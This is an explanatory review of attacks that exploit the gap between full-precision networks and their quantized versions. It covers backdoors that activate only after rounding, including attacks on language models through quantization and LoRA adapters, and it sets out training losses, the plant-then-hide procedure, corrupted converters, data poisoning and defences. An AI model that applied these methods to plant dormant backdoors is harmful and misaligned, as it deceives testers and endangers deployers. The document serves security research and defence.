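# Attacks that exploit the difference between a full-precision neural network and its quantized version

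## How quantization changes a network and who could exploit it

Quantization replaces a neural network's high-precision numbers with values from a small fixed set, usually the integers that fit in 8 or 4 bits. Engineers do it so that a network trained on large servers can run on a phone, camera, car or laptop. The full-precision network they train is the *source model*, and the quantized and converted network that runs on the device is the *shipped model*. The two agree on most inputs but not all, and since 2021 security researchers have shown several ways to exploit the difference. An attacker can plant behaviour that appears only after quantization, or search for inputs that fool only the shipped model. A team that tests only the source model will miss both kinds of attack.

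Quantization is common because it saves memory and computation. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) calculate in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that moving from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. On the smallest devices, quantization is almost unavoidable. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* that a trained network can take up a few hundred megabytes when the device has room for only a few, and that many low-power chips cannot do floating-point arithmetic.

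### From the training server to the device

Engineers building a face-recognition network for a security camera might train it on servers in 32-bit floating point and test it on images held out of training. They would then run it through a conversion tool such as Google's TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT), often with a calibration dataset, a small collection of typical inputs. The tool quantizes the network, merges some of its layers and writes a file for the target device. For microcontrollers and Google's Edge TPU accelerator, Google's guide *Post-training quantization* shows how to restrict every operation to integers, along with the network's input and output. A compiler or runtime maps those operations onto the chip, and the product ships.

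According to *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022), operators typically validate and debug only the original network, partly because one source model can have thousands of shipped versions. Facebook's networks, for example, ran on more than 2,000 different chip designs. Ma and colleagues give three reasons why someone who downloads a network would also inspect the full-precision version rather than the quantized one. Existing inspection tools expect 32-bit numbers, and some need gradients that a TensorFlow Lite file does not provide. Running an 8-bit network on a desktop processor is very slow (about six seconds per image on their machine) unless the user can write an emulator. And a user with ten quantized versions would have to do ten inspections instead of one.

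*Quantization Blindspots* (2025), a benchmark of defences against planted behaviour, found that the overwhelming majority of research evaluations also assume a 32-bit network, and it reports that this assumption is rarely true of real deployments. Even a team that tests a quantized network may be testing a simulation, in which floating-point hardware imitates the device's integer arithmetic. Nagel and colleagues warn that some operations, including element-wise addition, are hard to simulate accurately.

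### What rounding does to one weight

A network's weights are the constants that training adjusts. The most common scheme, uniform quantization, treats each weight *w* as follows:

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right),\, n,\, p\right)$$

The scale *s* is the distance between neighbouring quantized values, and *n* and *p* are the smallest and largest integers the format can hold (−128 and 127 for signed 8-bit integers). The converter divides the weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer and clips the result to the range from *n* to *p*. Multiplying this integer by the scale gives the value the device effectively uses.

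Quantizing a weight of 0.437 with a scale of 0.1 means dividing to get 4.37, rounding to 4, and multiplying back to get 0.4. The error is 0.037, and rounding to the nearest integer never produces an error above half the scale, here 0.05. Clipping can cause larger errors. A signed 4-bit format only covers integers from −8 to 7, so with the same scale a weight of 0.93 is clipped to 7 and becomes 0.7. A larger scale would avoid the clipping but make the rounding coarser for every other weight, and quantizers balance the two differently.

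The choice of quantization settings can greatly affect accuracy. When Nagel and colleagues quantized MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, to 8 bits, its accuracy fell from 71.72% to 0.12% with one scale for each array of weights, but only to 70.65% with a separate scale for each output channel. Both versions came from the same model and used the same number of bits, so "the 8-bit version" of a network is ambiguous unless the settings are given.

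Every weight between 0.35 and 0.45 also becomes 0.4. That range, the weight's *rounding interval*, contains about 3.4 million different 32-bit numbers. Each of the network's millions of weights has such an interval, so an enormous number of source models map to the same shipped model. These source models can behave differently from one another in full precision. Testing one of them therefore gives weak evidence about the shipped model, unless the tester has a separate reason to think that rounding changed little.

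This picture assumes that the scale stays fixed, but converters usually compute it from the weights. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) studied language-model formats in which the scale of each block of weights equals the largest absolute weight in the block. If an attacker holds that weight fixed, the intervals for the others are exact, and each runs between the midpoints to the neighbouring quantized values. The "k-quant" types in GGUF, a file format for running language models on ordinary computers, instead fit the scale to all the weights in a sub-block jointly. *Mind the Gap* (2025) explains that there is then no single weight to freeze, so an attacker has to estimate the intervals.

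Many devices quantize not only the weights but also the *activations*, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. A converter can round the weights in advance, but activations depend on the input, so the device has to round them each time it runs. To choose the range for activations, the converter runs the calibration dataset through the network and records the minimum and maximum values, according to Qualcomm's developer documentation. If an unusual input pushes an activation outside that range, the device clips it. Two users who convert the same source model with different calibration data can therefore ship different models, even if every weight rounds identically.

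Engineers can quantize a network after training or account for quantization during training. *Post-training quantization* converts a finished network without retraining it, which is usually good enough at 8 bits. *Quantization-aware training* simulates rounding while the network learns. The network computes its answers with rounded values, while the training algorithm adjusts the full-precision weights, passing its corrections through the rounding step as if the step were not there. This produces weights that tolerate rounding and usually gives better results at 4 bits, but it needs labelled data and a training setup, so people who download a finished network mostly use post-training quantization.

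Even quantization-aware training leaves a gap. Hao and colleagues used it to convert ResNet50, a standard image classifier, to 8 bits, and accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 72.1% to 70.1%. Two points look harmless. But the conversion turned 1,510 correct answers into wrong ones and 925 wrong answers into correct ones, so the two versions differed on 8.1% of the images, about four times what the drop in accuracy suggests. These images are *disagreement inputs*: inputs to which the source model and the shipped model give different answers. (The true share is probably higher, since the count leaves out images on which both versions were wrong in different ways.)

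### Backdoors, adversarial inputs and projected gradient descent

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a network, and a *trigger* is the input pattern that activates it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the standard example, a street-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a particular sticker. Accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1%, so a user who checked the classifier on a validation set would have had no reason to reject it.

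Two measurements describe such an attack. *Clean accuracy* is the network's accuracy on inputs without a trigger or other tampering. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants. The attacker wants both to be high, and a user's routine tests measure only clean accuracy.

A *quantization-conditioned backdoor* is dormant in the source model and active in the shipped model. For image classifiers, Ma and colleagues state the attacker's goal as four conditions. The source model must give the right answer both on clean inputs and on inputs with the trigger. The shipped model must give the right answer on clean inputs and the attacker's chosen answer on inputs with the trigger. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, this one must stay inactive in the source model even when the trigger is present, so a tester who knew the trigger could try it there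 and still see correct behaviour. Language models often need no trigger, and *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) notes that quantization alone can set off the harmful behaviour.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer even though nobody has tampered with the network. Researchers usually limit the allowed changes first, for example by letting each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and then search for the most damaging change within that limit.

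The usual search method is *projected gradient descent*: take a small step in a useful direction, return to the allowed set if the step has left it, and repeat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of the attack on an input as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 and can change by at most 8, and the step size is 1. After eight upward steps, the pixel is at 108. A ninth step takes it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

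The same procedure works on weights. Each weight's allowed set is its rounding interval, and the attacker uses gradient descent to reduce a loss that measures how much bad behaviour the source model still shows. A weight of 0.437 might move to 0.447 and then to 0.457, and the projection then returns it to 0.45, the edge of its interval. This changes the source model without changing the shipped model. Egashira and colleagues point out that the shipped model is certain to stay the same if every weight stays in its interval and the scale is unchanged, but that the intervals are not guaranteed to be wide enough to contain a source model that looks harmless, which has to be tested by experiment.

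Projected gradient descent is a strong method of searching for harmful inputs. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that other gradient-based methods would not do much better. But failing to find a harmful input does not show that none exists. Showing that requires a *robustness certificate*, a proof that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one.

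### Three attackers

An attacker's options depend mainly on which part of the pipeline they control. They may control the source model, the conversion tool, or only the input. These cases fit the capabilities that NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls "model control", "source code control" and "testing data control" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Researchers have published working attacks of all three kinds.

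An attacker who controls the source model trains the network for a client, or uploads it to a public hub such as Hugging Face, and the victim then quantizes it with an honest tool. The attacker has to know how that tool rounds, but the popular tools are public, so anyone can run them and check the result. The attacker cannot know whether a given user will quantize, or with which method. Egashira and colleagues deal with this by computing the rounding intervals for several methods and keeping the weights inside their overlap. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the attacker also knows the victim's dataset and training objective.

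This attack depends on the quantizer, so a small change in the conversion can weaken or cancel the planted behaviour. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires knowing the base model but not the victim's quantization settings. The attacker supplies only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises a language model without altering the model itself. The user adds the adapter to a trusted base model and quantizes the base. The attacker has trained the adapter to respond to the rounding error that quantization leaves in the base, using several public quantization methods because the victim's settings are unknown.

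An attacker who controls the conversion tool can add a backdoor to a clean model by changing how its weights are rounded. For example, a weight of 0.437 lies between the quantized values 0.4 and 0.5. A normal converter picks 0.4, but a corrupted one can pick 0.5 where that helps the attacker, and both are legitimate values in the finished file. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this attack in which the malicious code uses the gradients and the calibration data that the user supplies for the conversion. The attacker does not need to take part in training or see the network or the data directly. A software package with a misleading name, a dishonest conversion service or a rogue employee could put the code in place. Inspecting the source model cannot reveal this backdoor, because the rounding code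 adds it during conversion.

**An attacker who controls only the input** changes neither the network nor the quantization tool, and looks for inputs that the shipped model gets wrong and the source model gets right. The attack is easiest when the attacker has both models and can use their gradients together. Often the attacker can get only the shipped model, because it is in a device that anyone can buy while the source model stays on a company server. Hao and colleagues show that the attacker can then train a full-precision stand-in to imitate the shipped model, and can build stand-ins for both models, with less success, when the parameters of neither are available. The attacker also has to get the altered image in front of the camera or into its data stream. A backdoor scan would not detect this attack, even if run on the shipped model, because neither network contains a backdoor.

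## Training a classifier to fail only after quantization

In 2021, Hong and colleagues used quantization-aware training for the opposite of its usual purpose, to train image classifiers that malfunction when quantized. They used the image datasets CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and the standard networks AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2.

### Ordinary networks change little

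Quantization changes every network, so the team measured how much change to expect without an attack that targets quantization. They added random noise to AlexNet's weights 40 times, with the same mean and spread as the weight changes made by their attack. Quantizing these noisy networks reduced accuracy by 0 to 13 percentage points. They also trained 40 AlexNets with an ordinary backdoor, triggered by a white square in the corner of the image, and quantization changed the backdoor's success rate by 7 to 12 points. By comparison, quantizing the AlexNet trained with their attack to 8 bits reduced its accuracy by 59 points.

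Some of their later tests of ordinary backdoors show larger changes after quantization, but these changes benefit the user. On ResNet18, 4-bit quantization cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 98.3% to 34.9%, so coarse rounding can evidently break a backdoor that wasn't designed to survive it.

The attacker needs the rounding errors to push the output in a particular direction, so making a network fragile in general is not enough. An AlexNet trained to be as sensitive as possible to any change in its weights still scored 82.4% after 8-bit quantization, compared with 22.3% for one trained with the real attack.

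Rounding errors can change a network's output much more when they all have the same sign. Suppose one unit of a network adds up 1,000 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, and the quantization scale is 0.1. Each rounding error then lies between −0.05 and 0.05. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically off by about 0.9. If an attacker has chosen the weights so that they all round in the same direction, the sum can be off by nearly 50, even though no single weight moves further than it would in ordinary rounding.

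### The joint loss

To line up the errors, the attacker trains the source model and simulated quantized copies of it at the same time. For a backdoor, Hong and colleagues minimise

$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{i \in B} \left[\alpha\, \ell(f(x_t), y) + \beta\, \ell(Q_i(x_t), y_t)\right]$$

Here *f* is the source model, and *Q*ᵢ is its simulated copy at bit-width *i*. The function ℓ is cross-entropy, which is small when a network gives a high probability to the stated label. An ordinary training image is *x*, and its correct label is *y*. A training image with the trigger added is *x*ₜ, and the attacker's target label for it is *y*ₜ.

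For example, an attacker might want the quantized model to classify a photograph of a truck with a white square in the corner of the image as "airplane". The first term trains the source model to classify ordinary images correctly. The term weighted by α trains it to output "truck" even when the square is present, which keeps the backdoor dormant. The term weighted by β trains the quantized copies to output "airplane" when the square is present. Each training step rounds the current weights to every bit-width in the set *B*, such as 8, 7, 6 and 5 bits, runs all the copies, and adjusts the full-precision weights they share. Because training covers several bit-widths, the attacker does not have to guess which one the victim will choose.

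The formula has no term for the shipped model's answers on ordinary images. At 8 bits its clean accuracy mostly held up anyway. The attack was also fairly tolerant of its settings: reducing β from 1.0 to 0.1 lowered the backdoor's success on ResNet18 from 99.2% to 85.9% at 8 bits and made no difference at 4 bits. (Ma and colleagues object that training for both goals at once is unstable.)

The attack doesn't take unusual resources. The attacker starts with a normally trained network and retrains it for about 20 passes through the data to ruin its accuracy after quantization, or 50 to plant a backdoor. The experiments ran on a machine with four consumer graphics cards.

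### Ruined accuracy, chosen victims and a backdoor

The simplest version of the attack makes the quantized model useless. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a training term that maximised the quantized copies' loss could outweigh the term that keeps the full-precision model accurate. The team instead penalised the squared distance between each copy's loss and a target of 5, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 0.7%.

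On CIFAR-10, the attacked ResNet18 scored 93.2% at 32 bits and 10.0% at 8 bits, no better than guessing. A clean ResNet18 scored 93.6% at both precisions. The attacked VGG16 fell from 82.5% to 19.4%, and on Tiny ImageNet the attacked ResNet18 fell from 56.8% to 8.9%. Anyone who measured the quantized model's accuracy would notice the drop, so the attack only works on someone who tests the full-precision model alone. The result is interesting mainly because 8-bit rounding, which barely affects a clean network's accuracy, was enough to cause the failure.

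The damage is harder to notice when the attacker limits it to one class. The team applied the same penalty only to images of the target class. The 8-bit ResNet18 then had 0.0% accuracy on that class, down from 98.9% in the source model, and 92.4% on the other nine. Its overall accuracy fell to 83.2%, which might still make a careful user suspicious. At 4 bits, accuracy on the other classes also fell, to 12.1%. The attack was less reliable on Tiny ImageNet, where 8-bit quantization left target-class accuracy unchanged for ResNet18 and MobileNetV2.

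An attacker can also make the quantized model misclassify a single chosen image. The team tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten images per network, choosing a wrong label for each. With VGG16, all ten attacks worked at 8 bits, and overall accuracy was 85.6% both before and after quantization. With MobileNetV2, only one of the ten worked at 8 bits, but all ten did at 4 bits. When the attack works at 8 bits, an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal it, because the test set is very unlikely to contain the chosen image.

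A backdoor lets the attacker choose later which image to have misclassified, by adding a white square to it. The success rate is the share of all test images carrying the square that the network assigns to the target class. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to that class, so a network that ignores the square, leaving the backdoor dormant, still scores about 10%. Across VGG16, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, the rate was 9 to 29% before quantization and 96 to 100% after 4-bit quantization.

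At 8 bits, the backdoor's success rate on ResNet18 reached 99.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 91.4%. VGG16 was an exception. Its backdoor already had a 29.3% success rate in the source model, and 8-bit quantization raised it only to 30.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, 8-bit quantization activated the backdoor in all four networks, with success rates from 94.2% to 99.4%.

### When the victim uses a different quantizer

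If the victim's quantizer uses a different scale from the one the attacker simulated, the boundaries of every rounding interval move, and rounding errors that the attacker arranged to add up can cancel again. Hong and colleagues saw this when they trained ResNet18 to lose accuracy under one scale per layer and then quantized it to 8 bits with a separate scale for each channel. The attack failed, and accuracy stayed at 93.2%.

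Attacks trained against per-channel scales mostly worked whichever kind of scale the victim used. The 8-bit ResNet18's accuracy fell to 10.2% in each case, although at some other bit-widths the attack transferred only partially. PyTorch and TensorFlow use per-channel scales by default, so an attacker who trains with their default settings gets the more transferable attack.

More sophisticated quantizers gave mixed results. OMSE, which picks the scales that minimise the squared rounding error, cut the backdoor's success on ResNet18 to 25% when it also clipped activations, but success was 88% without clipping. OCS, which deals with unusually large weights, did not help at 8 bits, where success stayed above 99%. This fits the team's finding that the attacked networks have the same distribution of weights as clean ones, so there were no outliers for OCS to remove.

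The published numbers conflict for ACIQ, a common method that limits extreme activations. The main text reports about 99% backdoor success for ResNet18 at 8 bits, but the appendix lists 12.0%, with similarly low figures for AlexNet and MobileNetV2. If the appendix is right, ACIQ keeps the 8-bit backdoor inactive. It would not be a general defence, since the appendix also lists 96.0% for ResNet18 at 4 bits.

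The team also tried a quantizer that uses second-order information (how sharply the loss curves as the weights change) to round more carefully where the network is sensitive. It can keep a clean CIFAR-10 network at 93% accuracy with 4 bits, but the attacked ResNet18 fell to 9%. The experiment shows no resilience to the attack, although the paper's introduction credits this method with "some resilience". The team tested only the accuracy attack, so we don't know how well a backdoor would work with this quantizer.

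Measuring the curvature directly might help to detect the cruder attacks. Total curvature was about 124 for a clean ResNet18 and about 12,500, with huge variation, for one trained to lose accuracy when quantized. Backdoors affected curvature less consistently. On VGG16, the backdoored network had about half the curvature of the clean one, so a test for high curvature would have missed it.

### Retraining the downloaded network

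Fine-tuning the whole network on a small part of the training data removed the attacks. After fine-tuning and 8-bit quantization, the sabotaged ResNet18 had 93.4% accuracy, and the backdoor's success rate was 11.0%, about the same as for a clean network. Adding random noise as large as the rounding errors restored accuracy at 8 bits but not at 4 bits, and the backdoor still succeeded about 98% of the time.

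The authors suggest that their training pushes the network into an unstable region and that fine-tuning pulls it back, which would explain why a little fine-tuning works better than noise. But many people who download a finished network cannot retrain it. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a purpose-built defence for them.

Many users retrain only the last layer of a downloaded network to adapt it to their own classes, but this did not remove the sabotage. A sabotaged ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, with its last layer retrained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, had about 74% accuracy in full precision and 20 to 24% after quantization. Starting from a clean network gave 71% even at 4 bits. A backdoor also had some effect after retraining. When the trigger was present, the adapted network put 70% of images in one class, though not one the attacker had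 chosen.

### Attackers who do not supply the model

So far the attacker has handed over a finished network. In *federated learning*, many participants train one network together. Each participant computes updates on its own data and sends them to a central server, which often combines the updates without being able to inspect them individually. An attacker who joins can send updates computed from the joint loss.

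Hong and colleagues simulated 100 participants training AlexNet on CIFAR-10, each with 500 images. The attacker controlled five of the participants. The server picked ten participants at random for each round, so more than half the rounds included none of the attacker's five. These five behaved normally for about 2,000 rounds and then sent malicious updates for 350. In the 4-bit version of the shared network, backdoor success rose from 20% to 81%. At full precision, it stayed below 20%, with accuracy above 78%.

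This shows that a small minority can plant the behaviour, but the reported results are for 4 bits, where coarse rounding helps the attacker. The setting was also unrealistic. In the companion test of the accuracy attack, the malicious updates lowered the 4-bit network's score from 44% to 26%, but few engineers would ship a network that scored only 44% to begin with.

Huynh, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack*, assume a weaker attacker, who supplies only training data and knows nothing about the victim's network. The victim trains and quantizes the source model with code the attacker hasn't tampered with. The attacker prepares the data using two networks, a generator that produces the trigger pattern and a surrogate that stands in for the victim's model. The attacker trains them alternately, so that the generator adapts to the surrogate and the surrogate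 then adapts to the new trigger. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues had used the same setup in COMBAT, an ordinary backdoor attack in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

The new attack was tested on CIFAR-10, the face dataset CelebA and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and against existing backdoor defences. People who train the source model themselves, using code they control, still have little protection against the attack if some of their training images came from the web.

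An attacker who only supplies data has a harder job than one who sets the weights directly, because they have to influence where each weight falls in its rounding interval through a training run they never see. *On the Robustness of Neural Networks Quantization against Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that existing poisoning attacks meant to lower accuracy often became largely ineffective once the victim quantized the network. Versions designed with quantization in mind did better, so poisoned data probably has to account for quantization to work well against a quantized network.

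### A replication, and the smallest weight change that matters

In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) trained the quantization backdoor again on the same networks and datasets. Their loss adds a term that keeps the quantized copies accurate on ordinary images. The table compares attack success rates on CIFAR-10; the 2026 figures are averages over repeated runs.

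| Network | Hong and colleagues: 32 / 8 / 4 bits | Evans and Tanner: 32 / 8 / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 9.6% / 95.9% / 94.2% | 14.8% / 91.8% / 78.2% |
| VGG16 | 29.3% / 30.8% / 96.2% | 12.8% / 12.8% / 90.3% |
| ResNet18 | 11.3% / 99.2% / 100% | 24.4% / 99.6% / 99.95% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% / 96.6% / 99.9% | 11.0% / 85.7% / 88.7% |

In the replication, as in the original 2021 work, 8-bit quantization activated the backdoor in three of the four networks but not in VGG16. On Tiny ImageNet it also worked on VGG16, with an average of 73.4%, but the standard deviation of 47.5 points means that at least one run must have largely failed. Because the replication reused the 2021 team's quantization code, it confirms the training method but adds no evidence about other quantizers.

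The same training works with other kinds of compression. Evans and Tanner trained the language model RoBERTa with a backdoor meant to activate after pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Pruning 5% of the weights raised the backdoor's success rate from 1.0% to 99.7%.

Their theory asks how far the weights must move before a network's answer can change at all. For a given image, let the *margin* γ be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Let *L* be the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the weights. The answer can change only if

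$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert$$

where ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the weight change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. To change the answer, the correct score and its rival have to close a gap of γ. The smallest overall movement that does this is for each to move by γ/2, which makes a total change of γ/√2. A weight change of size ‖Δθ‖ moves the scores by at most *L*‖Δθ‖, and if that is less than γ/√2, the answer stays the same.

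They also derive the exact size of the smallest weight change that suffices when only one layer is changed, provided that the later layers can be inverted near the current values. If the layer receives an input *z* for a single image and its output has to move by δ, this minimum is ‖δ‖/‖*z*‖. In a five-layer test network, gradient descent never changed the answer with a smaller weight change than predicted. Its closest success used a change of size 0.110, against a minimum of 0.104.

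Evans and Tanner then applied the general bound to one image and a ResNet18 with a backdoor that pruning activates. The margin was 2.55 and *L* was about 564, so no weight change smaller than about 0.0032 could alter the answer. Pruning 10% of the weights made a change of 0.0020, below this limit. The answer changed at 17% pruning, where the weight change was 0.0914, almost 30 times the limit.

They call 10% pruning "certifiably safe" for this image, which is a little too strong. They estimated *L* from the slope at the source model's weights, using a method that approaches the largest slope from below. A proof would need an upper bound on *L* that holds everywhere between the source model and the pruned one.

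They did not calculate the bound for quantization, but a rough estimate suggests 8-bit rounding far exceeds it. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights. Suppose the largest weight in each layer is 0.1, five times the standard deviation that the 2021 team measured in their ResNet18 models. The 8-bit scale is then 0.1/127, or about 0.0008, and a typical rounding error is about 0.00023. Eleven million such errors combine into a weight change of about 0.75, more than 200 times the limit of 0.0032. With the same margin and the same *L*, the change would drop below the limit only at about 16 bits. Rounding the activations would add changes that the theorem does not cover.

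A network outside the limit may still give the same answer after quantization. A clean ResNet18 is presumably also far outside it at 8 bits, but loses no accuracy because its rounding errors mostly cancel. The bound has to allow for rounding errors in the worst possible direction, which is the one an attacker trains for, so at 8 bits it cannot distinguish a safe network from a sabotaged one. It might do so for a network with much larger margins or a much smaller *L*. Even then, a tester would have to compute the bound separately for each image, and would need the margins of images that contain the trigger to rule out a backdoor.

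## A dormant backdoor in traffic-sign classifiers

When Hong and colleagues used joint training on VGG16, 8-bit quantization barely activated the backdoor. Evans and Tanner had the same problem. Ma and colleagues, also using CIFAR-10 images, reached a 99.35% attack success rate on an 8-bit VGG16 by training in two steps instead of one. They used the standard TensorFlow Lite converter, and one of their datasets consists of photographs of German traffic signs.

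### Why they gave up joint training

Their first attempt used a joint loss much like Hong and colleagues'. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the 8-bit model's clean accuracy began to fall after about 50 passes through the data and then fluctuated. The attack success rate rose but also fluctuated, and the team could not find a good point to stop training.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difficulty to conflicting goals. Training updates the weights as if rounding did not happen, so for an image of a truck with a white square, one part of the loss pushes the weights towards predicting "truck" while another pushes them towards "airplane". Both goals can be met only if rounding changes the prediction, but the gradient doesn't indicate where the rounding boundaries are.

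Joint training can still work, but its results can vary widely between runs. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) used it against PyTorch's converter and repeated each experiment. On CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 99.7% for VGG16 but 80.0% for ResNet18, with a standard deviation of 37.2 points. On traffic signs, ResNet18 was reliable at 99.9%, but MobileNet averaged 73.9%, with a standard deviation of 31.9 points. Such large spreads mean that some runs worked and others mostly failed. An attacker can test every run and publish only a good one, so the instability adds computing time but doesn't prevent the attack.

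### Plant the backdoor, then hide it

In the first step, Ma and colleagues plant an ordinary backdoor in a source model that the victim never receives. They put a 6×6-pixel white square in the bottom right corner of about 1% of the training images, change the labels of those images to the target class, and train the model for 100 passes through the data. The backdoor then works almost every time in full precision and carries over to a converted copy.

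In the second step, they retrain the source model on images that carry the square but have their correct labels. This alone would remove the backdoor from both versions. To keep it in the quantized one, they penalise any change in the quantized weights and use projected gradient descent to hold the scale fixed and keep every weight within half a quantization step of where it started. (Some weights can still cross a rounding boundary within half a step, so the penalty is needed; later attacks on language models use the exact rounding intervals.) Attack success in the quantized model stayed close to 100% with these limits but fell as retraining went on without them.

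A single weight is enough to show the trick. Suppose the scale is 0.1, the weight is 0.2, and the trigger produces an input of 10. The unit fires if the weight times the input exceeds 1.75. After the first step the product is 2.0 in both versions, so both fire. In the second step, the attacker lowers the weight to 0.151:

| | Weight in use | Weight × 10 | Above 1.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.151 | 1.51 | No |
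| Shipped model | 0.2 | 2.0 | Yes |

The converter still rounds 0.151 to 0.2. Any weight between 0.15 and 0.175 would have done the job.

A typical 8-bit scale is much finer than 0.1, though. Tian and colleagues give the example of a simple rule that sets the scale by dividing the range of a layer's weights by 256. If the weights run from −1 to 1, the scale is about 0.0078 and each rounding error is at most 0.0039. With an input of 10, a single rounding error changes the product by at most 0.039, which would rarely matter.

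The attacker therefore needs many weights whose errors shift the sum in the same direction, as in the earlier example of 1,000 weights. At this 8-bit scale, 1,000 such errors can shift the sum by 3.9, while independent errors would typically shift it by only about 0.07. Units in the last layers of ResNet18 add up as many as 4,608 products, so the attacker has plenty of weights to use. Retraining finds a suitable combination, so the attacker doesn't have to pick the weights by hand.

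The retraining needs the quantized model's output at every step, which nearly stopped the project because a single pass through CIFAR-10 would have taken about 83 hours on the team's computer. The team wrote an emulator that stores the quantized model's integers as floating-point numbers (5 becomes 5.0), which cut a pass to about two minutes on a machine with one consumer graphics card.

### Results on digits, objects and traffic signs

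The traffic signs come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 kinds of sign, 39,208 training images and 12,630 test images. Ma and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They converted every network with TensorFlow Lite's full integer mode, which uses 8-bit weights and activations.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy: source / shipped | Attack success: source / shipped |
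|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG16 | 99.27% / 99.55% | 1.04% / 99.26% |
| MNIST | ResNet18 | 99.41% / 99.65% | 0.24% / 100% |
| MNIST | ResNet50 | 99.50% / 99.68% | 0.22% / 99.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 92.39% / 92.08% | 0.81% / 99.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 93.93% / 93.47% | 0.63% / 99.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 94.23% / 93.80% | 0.50% / 99.78% |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 98.65% / 98.85% | 0.41% / 98.79% |
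| GTSRB | ResNet18 | 98.67% / 98.68% | 0.25% / 99.84% |
| GTSRB | ResNet50 | 98.65% / 99.11% | 0.27% / 99.52% |

The backdoor is about as dormant as it could be, because a clean network would produce the remaining fraction of a percent through ordinary mistakes. (The CIFAR-10 figures are far below Hong and colleagues' roughly 10%, so they can't include images that already belong to the target class.) The results varied negligibly over ten repetitions.

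Clean accuracy is almost no help in detecting the backdoor. Every shipped model scored within a quarter of a percentage point of an untampered network after the same conversion. The one slight sign of tampering is that on MNIST and GTSRB, all six shipped models were slightly more accurate than their source models, whereas quantization changed the clean networks' accuracy by at most 0.02 points. A likely reason is that the second step disturbs the source model but not the shipped one. The largest gap, for ResNet50 on traffic signs, amounts to about 58 test images, and few users would investigate a network that improved when they compressed it.

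The attack depends little on how the user configures TensorFlow Lite. On CIFAR-10, the same source models had success rates of 99.4% to 99.8% in two other modes, one with 16-bit activations and one that sets the activation range while the network runs. All three modes round the weights identically, and the attack uses only the weights. The calibration images hardly matter for the same reason. When the team calibrated a CIFAR-10 network with traffic signs, clean accuracy dropped by about two points and the backdoor still worked on every image. The jointly trained networks of Tian and colleagues were more sensitive to the choice of calibration images. For VGG16 on traffic signs, success fell from 88.1% to 56.5% when the images came from a very different source.

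There is less evidence on PyTorch Mobile, which was then in beta. Ma and colleagues tested it only with VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The backdoor succeeded 0.7% of the time in the source model and 99.5% of the time after conversion for either desktop or phone processors, which round weights differently. Ma's team didn't test traffic signs in PyTorch, so the evidence there comes from Tian's less reliable joint training.

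Ma and colleagues reported the attack to the TensorFlow Lite team at Google. They say the team confirmed that tuning the tool cannot fix the problem, because it comes from post-training quantization in general. This fits the one-weight example, where any converter that rounds predictably to the nearest value will turn 0.151 into 0.2. A finer scale makes the attack harder, but it still works the same way. As a defense, Ma and colleagues recommend that users add a little random noise to the weights before conversion.

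### A second team's difficulty

Li and colleagues could not reproduce the attacked model's reported accuracy when they repeated the attack to test their defence, *Nearest is Not Dearest*. Using the original PyTorch code and published settings, they tried more than five times and never got a ResNet18 source model above 86.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They give the original figure as 93.44%, but in the original tables that is the clean network's accuracy, and the attacked network's is 93.93%. On Tiny ImageNet, their attacked model scored 35.5%, while a clean one usually scores around 58%.

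This matters because the attack depends on somebody choosing the network. Few people would download a classifier with 86% accuracy if others offered 93%.

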